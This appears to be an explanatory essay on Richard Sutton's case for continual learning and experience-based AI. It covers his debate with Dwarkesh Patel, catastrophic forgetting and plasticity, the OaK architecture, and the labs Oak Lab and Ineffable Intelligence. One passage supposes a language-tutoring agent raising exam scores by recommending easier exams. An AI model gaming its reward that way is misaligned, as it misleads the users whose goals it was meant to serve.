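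However, the three changes that Liu and colleagues made are very general. None is explicitly about gravity, and Sutton argues mainly against building in detailed knowledge of a particular subject. The exception may be the decision to show the network exactly two past positions. Liu and colleagues chose two because they already knew that Newton's law needs only a planet's position and velocity. Someone looking for an unknown law would have had to try other numbers too, and would probably have chosen the wrong one, because the network predicted orbits better with 100 positions.

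## Does general intelligence require learning from one's own experience?

Richard Sutton thinks general intelligence requires learning from one's own experience. According to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026), he has called large language models a "dead end" for superintelligence and believes that true AI must keep learning while people use it, an ability researchers call continual learning. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who has debated this with Sutton, agrees that AI systems will need something like continual learning, but he disagrees that imitating people is the wrong way to start.

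### The case against starting with imitation

Sutton made his argument in Patel's *Richard Sutton*, an interview from September 2025. It has five steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve goals. A system without goals merely behaves.
2. Predicting the next token is not a goal, because it changes nothing in the world.
3. Without a goal, nothing a system could do or say is better than anything else, so there is no right action.
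4. Prior knowledge is an early belief about what is true or right. If no action is right, there is nothing for such a belief to be about.
5. Imitation therefore gives a system no foundation for learning from experience later.

The first step relies on McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, which leaves open whose goals they are. A good accountant pursues the client's goals, and a language model might similarly pursue its user's.

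Patel suggested that next-token prediction is itself a goal. Sutton replied that the model's predictions have no influence on the tokens it receives. Patel's later essay, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, described imitation as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, in which a good prediction earns the reward. This is a loose use of "reinforcement learning", because a guess in pretraining never affects what comes next, so the model is never trained on the results of its mistakes.

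But the second step describes only pretraining, after which developers reward models for correct proofs and working programs. Sutton accepted that a model looking for a proof can have a goal. He thinks mathematics is a special case, because a system can calculate what follows from its assumptions, whereas it has to learn about the physical world by seeing what happens.

The fourth step is the weakest. Someone might read about Lisbon's trams with no intention of going there, then move to Lisbon and find the knowledge useful. They need a goal only when they use the knowledge.

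The conclusion also conflicts with the evidence. AlphaStar became far better at StarCraft II when it imitated people before it trained to win. Patel argues that reward training from scratch could not have produced models that win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, because a model has to get some answers right before reward can reinforce them.

Sutton also makes a more modest argument, which is the one in "The Bitter Lesson". He told Patel that starting with human knowledge need not be bad in principle but has always turned out badly in practice. Patel replies by comparing pretraining data to fossil fuels, a comparison he takes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. Fossil fuels will run out, but nobody could have gone straight from water wheels to solar panels. AlphaGo was superhuman even though it had learned from human games, and AlphaZero, which learned without them,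 came later.

By 2026 the two sides disagreed less. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". Javed, his former student, said developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards.

Sutton also told Patel that nothing surprises a language model, meaning that it doesn't adjust when something unexpected happens. Patel pointed out that models working on a mathematics problem often drop a failing approach and try another. Sutton is right that the network's weights stay the same during use, but the model's behaviour does change. The change lasts only while what happened remains in the model's context.

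### Do children and animals imitate?

Sutton supports his argument by claiming that animals learn by trial and error and by predicting what will happen, never from examples of the right action. When Patel said that children start by copying people, Sutton disagreed and described babies waving their hands and moving their eyes, which nobody teaches them to do.

He is right in a narrow sense, because nobody can show a baby which muscles to use. Javed told Sequoia Capital that if he moved his mouth, tongue and vocal cords exactly as Sutton does to say "Paris", a different sound would come out. A young zebra finch also has to find the right movements itself. It memorises an adult's song, then practises by trial and error for weeks until its own song matches. But the finch is still copying, and one that never hears an adult sing develops an abnormal song.

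Evidence on newborns gives Sutton some support. In 1977 Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that babies two to three weeks old stuck out their tongues after an adult did so. But in 2016 Janine Oostenbroek and colleagues tested 106 babies with a range of gestures during their first nine weeks and found no reliable imitation.

Older children copy a great deal, sometimes more than they should. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed chimpanzees and young children how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, with some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees could see that these steps were pointless and mostly skipped them, but the children still copied them.

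Copying even the steps that seem pointless may be why people learn so much from one another. Patel described the work of the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who studies how culture accumulates. To live on seals in the Arctic, people have to know how to make bait, find the animals and prepare the meat so that it doesn't poison them. Nobody could work this out alone, so each generation copies its elders and perhaps makes small improvements. A child who skipped every step that seemed pointless might skip the one that prevents poisoning.

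Squirrels may learn something by watching each other, even though, as Sutton likes to say, they don't go to school. In a 1980 experiment by Weigl and Hanson, red squirrels became better at eating hickory nuts after watching an experienced squirrel eat them. This may not be true imitation, since watching could simply have drawn their attention to the nuts.

Sutton accepted Henrich's account but called cultural learning a small addition to trial and error. He thinks anyone who understood a squirrel would almost understand human intelligence, with language as "a small veneer on the surface". Patel thinks the thing to explain is what makes people special, since no other animal can go to the moon or make semiconductors.

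Evolution makes Sutton's view somewhat plausible, because animals took hundreds of millions of years to reach the level of a squirrel, and people then added language fairly quickly. But language models learned language without first learning to climb trees or find nuts. Sutton admits that their success surprised him, and he told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is perhaps 20 or 25% of intelligence.

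### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025) argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that the supply of useful human data is running out, and that it can't contain theorems or technologies nobody has thought of. They would like agents to learn by acting instead, because such agents produce their own data, which can get better as they do. AlphaProof, for example, began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by working with a proof checker.

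One of Silver and Sutton's examples is a health assistant that would follow the same person for months or years, using data from a wearable device as well as conversation. A chatbot typically answers a question about sleep and carries little or nothing over to the next conversation. The health assistant's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity. Before recommending a gym, it would predict how the person's sleep and heart rate would change, and it would later compare that prediction with what happened.

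They want rewards to measure results because a judge who only reads the agent's suggestions can limit what the agent learns. An expert might reject a strange cake recipe that people would have loved. If the agent is rewarded when people enjoy the cake, it can discover that the expert was wrong.

Users would still choose the goal. If someone asked for help with Spanish, a separate network might select the person's exam results as the reward, then adjust that choice based on how satisfied the person was. An agent could raise exam results by recommending easier exams, but Silver and Sutton hope that user feedback would correct such mistakes.

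Learning from experience is harder when results come slowly. Patel asked how an agent could learn to run a startup if the reward came only after ten years. Sutton answered that it would learn to predict its eventual success and get feedback whenever the prediction changed, as a chess player can. This works in chess because a program can finish millions of games and check its predictions against the results. An agent can't found millions of startups, so it would probably have to base its early predictions on people's experience, which is an argument for starting with human knowledge.

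Silver and Sutton accept that human data has been useful. In their account, systems like AlphaZero could discover their own knowledge but were limited to simulated problems with clear rewards, while the language models that followed handled a much wider range of tasks but lost that ability. Silver and Sutton hope to combine the strengths of both.

### Why networks forget, and why they stop learning

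Letting a network learn during use sounds simple, but new training can destroy old skills. This is known as catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a delivery robot predicts how late it will be by adding up weights. It has learned that rain costs 6 minutes and the hill costs 4, so it correctly expects a rainy trip over the hill to be 10 minutes late. One rainy day it takes a tunnel for the first time and arrives punctually. It had predicted a delay of 6 minutes, because the weight for the tunnel was still zero. Training now corrects the two weights that produced the prediction:

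$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha_i\,(y - \hat y)$$

$\hat y$ is the predicted delay, $y$ is the actual delay and $\alpha_i$ is the step size, which controls how far each weight moves. If both step sizes are 0.5, the weight for rain falls from 6 to 3 and the weight for the tunnel falls from 0 to −3. The robot is now right about the tunnel, but it expects a delay of only 7 minutes on a rainy trip over the hill, so it has lost knowledge about a route it didn't take.

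Sutton would give every weight its own step size. If the step size is 0.01 for rain and 0.99 for the tunnel, the weight for rain falls only to 5.94. The robot is still right about the tunnel, and its prediction for the hill is 9.94. These step sizes make sense for a robot that has driven through rain a thousand times and through the tunnel once. According to Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), the system would have to learn the step sizes itself, by checking its changes against later data. Learning them is much harder in a network with billions of weights.

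Networks can also gradually lose the ability to learn, which researchers call loss of plasticity. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) describes networks trained on thousands of tasks in a row, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the accuracy of a simple linear model. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

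Sutton explained the likely cause to Sequoia Capital. A network starts with random weights, which give its units (the small components that respond to patterns) a useful variety. Training uses up this variety, and nothing replaces it. In many networks, for example, a unit that outputs zero for every picture receives no further corrections, so it stays useless.

Continual backpropagation, an algorithm that Sutton helped develop, trains a network in the usual way but keeps replacing a few of its least useful units with new random ones. If a new unit helps, training strengthens it. In the 2023 experiments, this prevented the decline on the picture tasks and also worked in a preliminary test with reinforcement learning.

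Replacing rarely useful units doesn't cure forgetting by itself, and it may erase a skill that the network rarely needs. Sutton thinks individual step sizes and a supply of new units would together make forgetting "totally curable". But Javed doubts that developers could add these methods to an existing language model. They would have to train a new one from scratch, because the network needs to learn how to learn while it learns everything else.

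### A world too big to learn in advance

Sutton and Javed want continual learning mainly because of what they call the big world hypothesis, which is that the world is far more complicated than any agent in it, partly because it contains other agents. Two equally complicated minds can't hold complete models of each other. Every agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best to keep adjusting them to the part of the world it is in.

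Suppose an agent can store only one number and must predict each day's temperature, which is 5 degrees for half the year and 25 for the other half. Any fixed number is wrong by at least 10 degrees on average. An agent that moves its number halfway towards each day's temperature is wrong by 20 degrees when the season changes, then by 10, 5 and so on, but its average error over the year is about 0.2 degrees.

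A larger agent could learn the calendar and predict the changes. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which no agent is ever large enough to stop learning, because each agent is limited by being part of its environment.

Sutton told Sequoia Capital that training on artificial data is "a big mistake" because any simulation is much smaller than the world and people have to decide what goes into it. The interviewer objected that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation and do well. Javed replied that teams of engineers have to find and fix the errors in such a simulation. He would rather have agents learn their own simulators, which they can then correct from experience.

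This is a strong argument that a fixed model will always lack something, but a weaker argument that it can't be good enough, because what counts as good enough depends on the job. A translator who never learned anything new would still be useful for years, but a new employee who couldn't learn colleagues' names would soon be hard to work with.

### How OaK would work

Sutton's design for an agent that keeps learning is called OaK, for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving and a rule for when to stop, such as walking towards a door and stopping on reaching it. The knowledge consists of predictions about what each option will lead to.

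In his MIT lecture in May 2026, Sutton showed a video of a baby moving from one toy to another, as The Tech reports. He thinks that babies set themselves problems when they play, such as getting a toy to make its sound again, and that a general agent must do the same. A blog post by galtay lists the eight things that OaK does, all at the same time. Here they are with a baby and a rattle as the example:

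1. It learns how to get reward and how to estimate future reward.
2. It builds new features, which are ways of describing a situation, from the ones it already has. A baby that can recognise a toy and a noise might form the feature "the rattle is making its noise".
3. It ranks the features.
4. It turns each of the best features into a problem, such as getting the rattle to make its noise again.
5. It learns an option that solves the problem. The baby shakes the rattle until it hears the noise.
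6. It learns what the option leads to. Perhaps a parent comes over.
7. It uses these predictions to plan.
8. It records how useful everything has been, so that it can discard what it doesn't need.

The agent could then use what it had learned to build further features and options. A person planning a trip, for example, thinks about taking a plane without thinking about each step to the gate. Sutton wants an agent to discover such large units of behaviour itself, because no designer can know in advance which ones it will need.

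The problems an agent sets itself should not conflict with its real goal. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which describes OaK as an extension of its method, proposes that an agent should keep counting its ordinary rewards while it works on a problem, and add a bonus for reaching the target feature. Suppose reaching a door earns a bonus of 10. A route past a hot stove gives a reward of −8 for pain, and a longer route gives −2 for effort. The agent will learn the longer route because it scores 8 in total, while the route past the stove scores 2. If the agent counted only the bonus, it might learn the route past the stove and burn itself.

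Nobody can build the whole OaK design yet. Sutton's 2025 slides rated the progress on each part, from "seems done" to having many ideas but no specific proposal. He told the MIT audience that the main obstacle is the lack of reliable continual learning, and that he can't show OaK working at a large scale without it. Researchers also need a good way to generate new features from old ones. Even so, he thinks the core of a general agent might fit into about five pages of code.

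Meta's V-JEPA 2 has learned a model and plans with it to control a robot arm, so Sutton went too far when he told Sequoia Capital that no system in the field had done this. He partly acknowledged the overstatement at the time, and Javed immediately narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions the system has discovered for itself, which is much closer to what OaK is supposed to add.

### Oak Lab and Ineffable Intelligence

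Sutton and Javed founded Oak Lab in July 2026 after leaving Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sutton called current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient". BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that Oak Lab's algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, whereas DQN relied heavily on replaying its experience. The lab's long-term aim is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

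Javed told Sequoia Capital that this is impossible with today's hardware, but might be possible in five to ten years. Sutton calculated that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it improves about a hundredfold in ten years, so an agent that needs 2,000 watts now would need 20 by then. In five years, the same rate gives only a tenfold improvement. Javed also expects the new methods to perform worse than existing ones at first, so he thinks large companies won't pursue them. He may be right, but then outsiders couldn't learn much from poor early results about whether the approach works.

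Ineffable Intelligence, the company of David Silver, who led much of the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, has far more money. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he wants to build an "endlessly learning superintelligence" that discovers the foundations of all knowledge for itself. By April 2026 the company had raised 1.1 billion dollars and was valued at 5.1 billion, without an established product, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás da startup bilionária de IA* (2026). Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) reports that it agreed in June to use Google's cloud computers. In September it added six co-founders, several from Google DeepMind and another AI company, InstaDeep.

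Neither company is known to have demonstrated a general agent that learns continually. Ineffable's funding shows that investors trust Silver, whose earlier systems were extraordinary. But those systems learned games with fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Can notes and retraining do the same job?

Language models already have partial substitutes for continual learning. They can keep a long record of what has happened or write notes for later, and their developers can update their weights from time to time.

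The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that a record can be enough for short tasks. With no change to its weights, GPT-6 Astra played the unfamiliar games almost perfectly when the software preserved its reasoning, but it did much worse when it had only the notes it chose to keep. So notes can leave out much of what a system has learned, even in a small game whose rules stay fixed.

A job lasts much longer than a game. Suppose an employee reads and writes 20,000 words a day. A model doing the same job would fill a context window of a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, in less than eight working weeks. It would then have to summarise earlier material, and the summary might omit details that matter next year.

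Some kinds of learning are also hard to write down. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense that tells them where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to by watching their feet. A note saying "watch your feet" would be good advice, but it wouldn't replace the practice. Notes probably work best for facts and rules, such as a client's preferences.

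Retraining can teach skills as well as facts. SIMA 2 improved greatly at the game ASKA when it practised and then trained on its own attempts. The programming company Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from many users at once. Javed accepts that this is continual learning, and the large batches help to prevent forgetting. He objects that this method doesn't let one person teach their own copy something specific, because most people don't produce enough data for a batch.

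Rewarding a model only for its final results is also a slow way for it to learn from experience. Patel points out that an attempt may be tens of thousands of tokens long, yet a verdict of right or wrong provides at most one bit of information, and only about 0.14 bits on average if the model succeeds 2% of the time. Animals learn from everything they see along the way. A language model could in principle train on everything it observes too, but Patel has heard from researchers that the simplest version of this doesn't work well. He suggests letting a model choose when to fine-tune and on what, and rewarding it when this helps with later problems, though he doesn't know whether this would work.

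Sutton insists that the weights have to change. But Silver and Sutton wrote in 2025 that an agent can adapt to experience "by any means", including by using what is in its context. By that standard, Astra learned from experience when it played ARC-AGI-3, as did AdA in XLand. It is much less clear whether adapting through context alone would still work over years. One test would be to give two copies of a model the same unfamiliar job for a year, let only one update its weights, and see whether the other falls behind.
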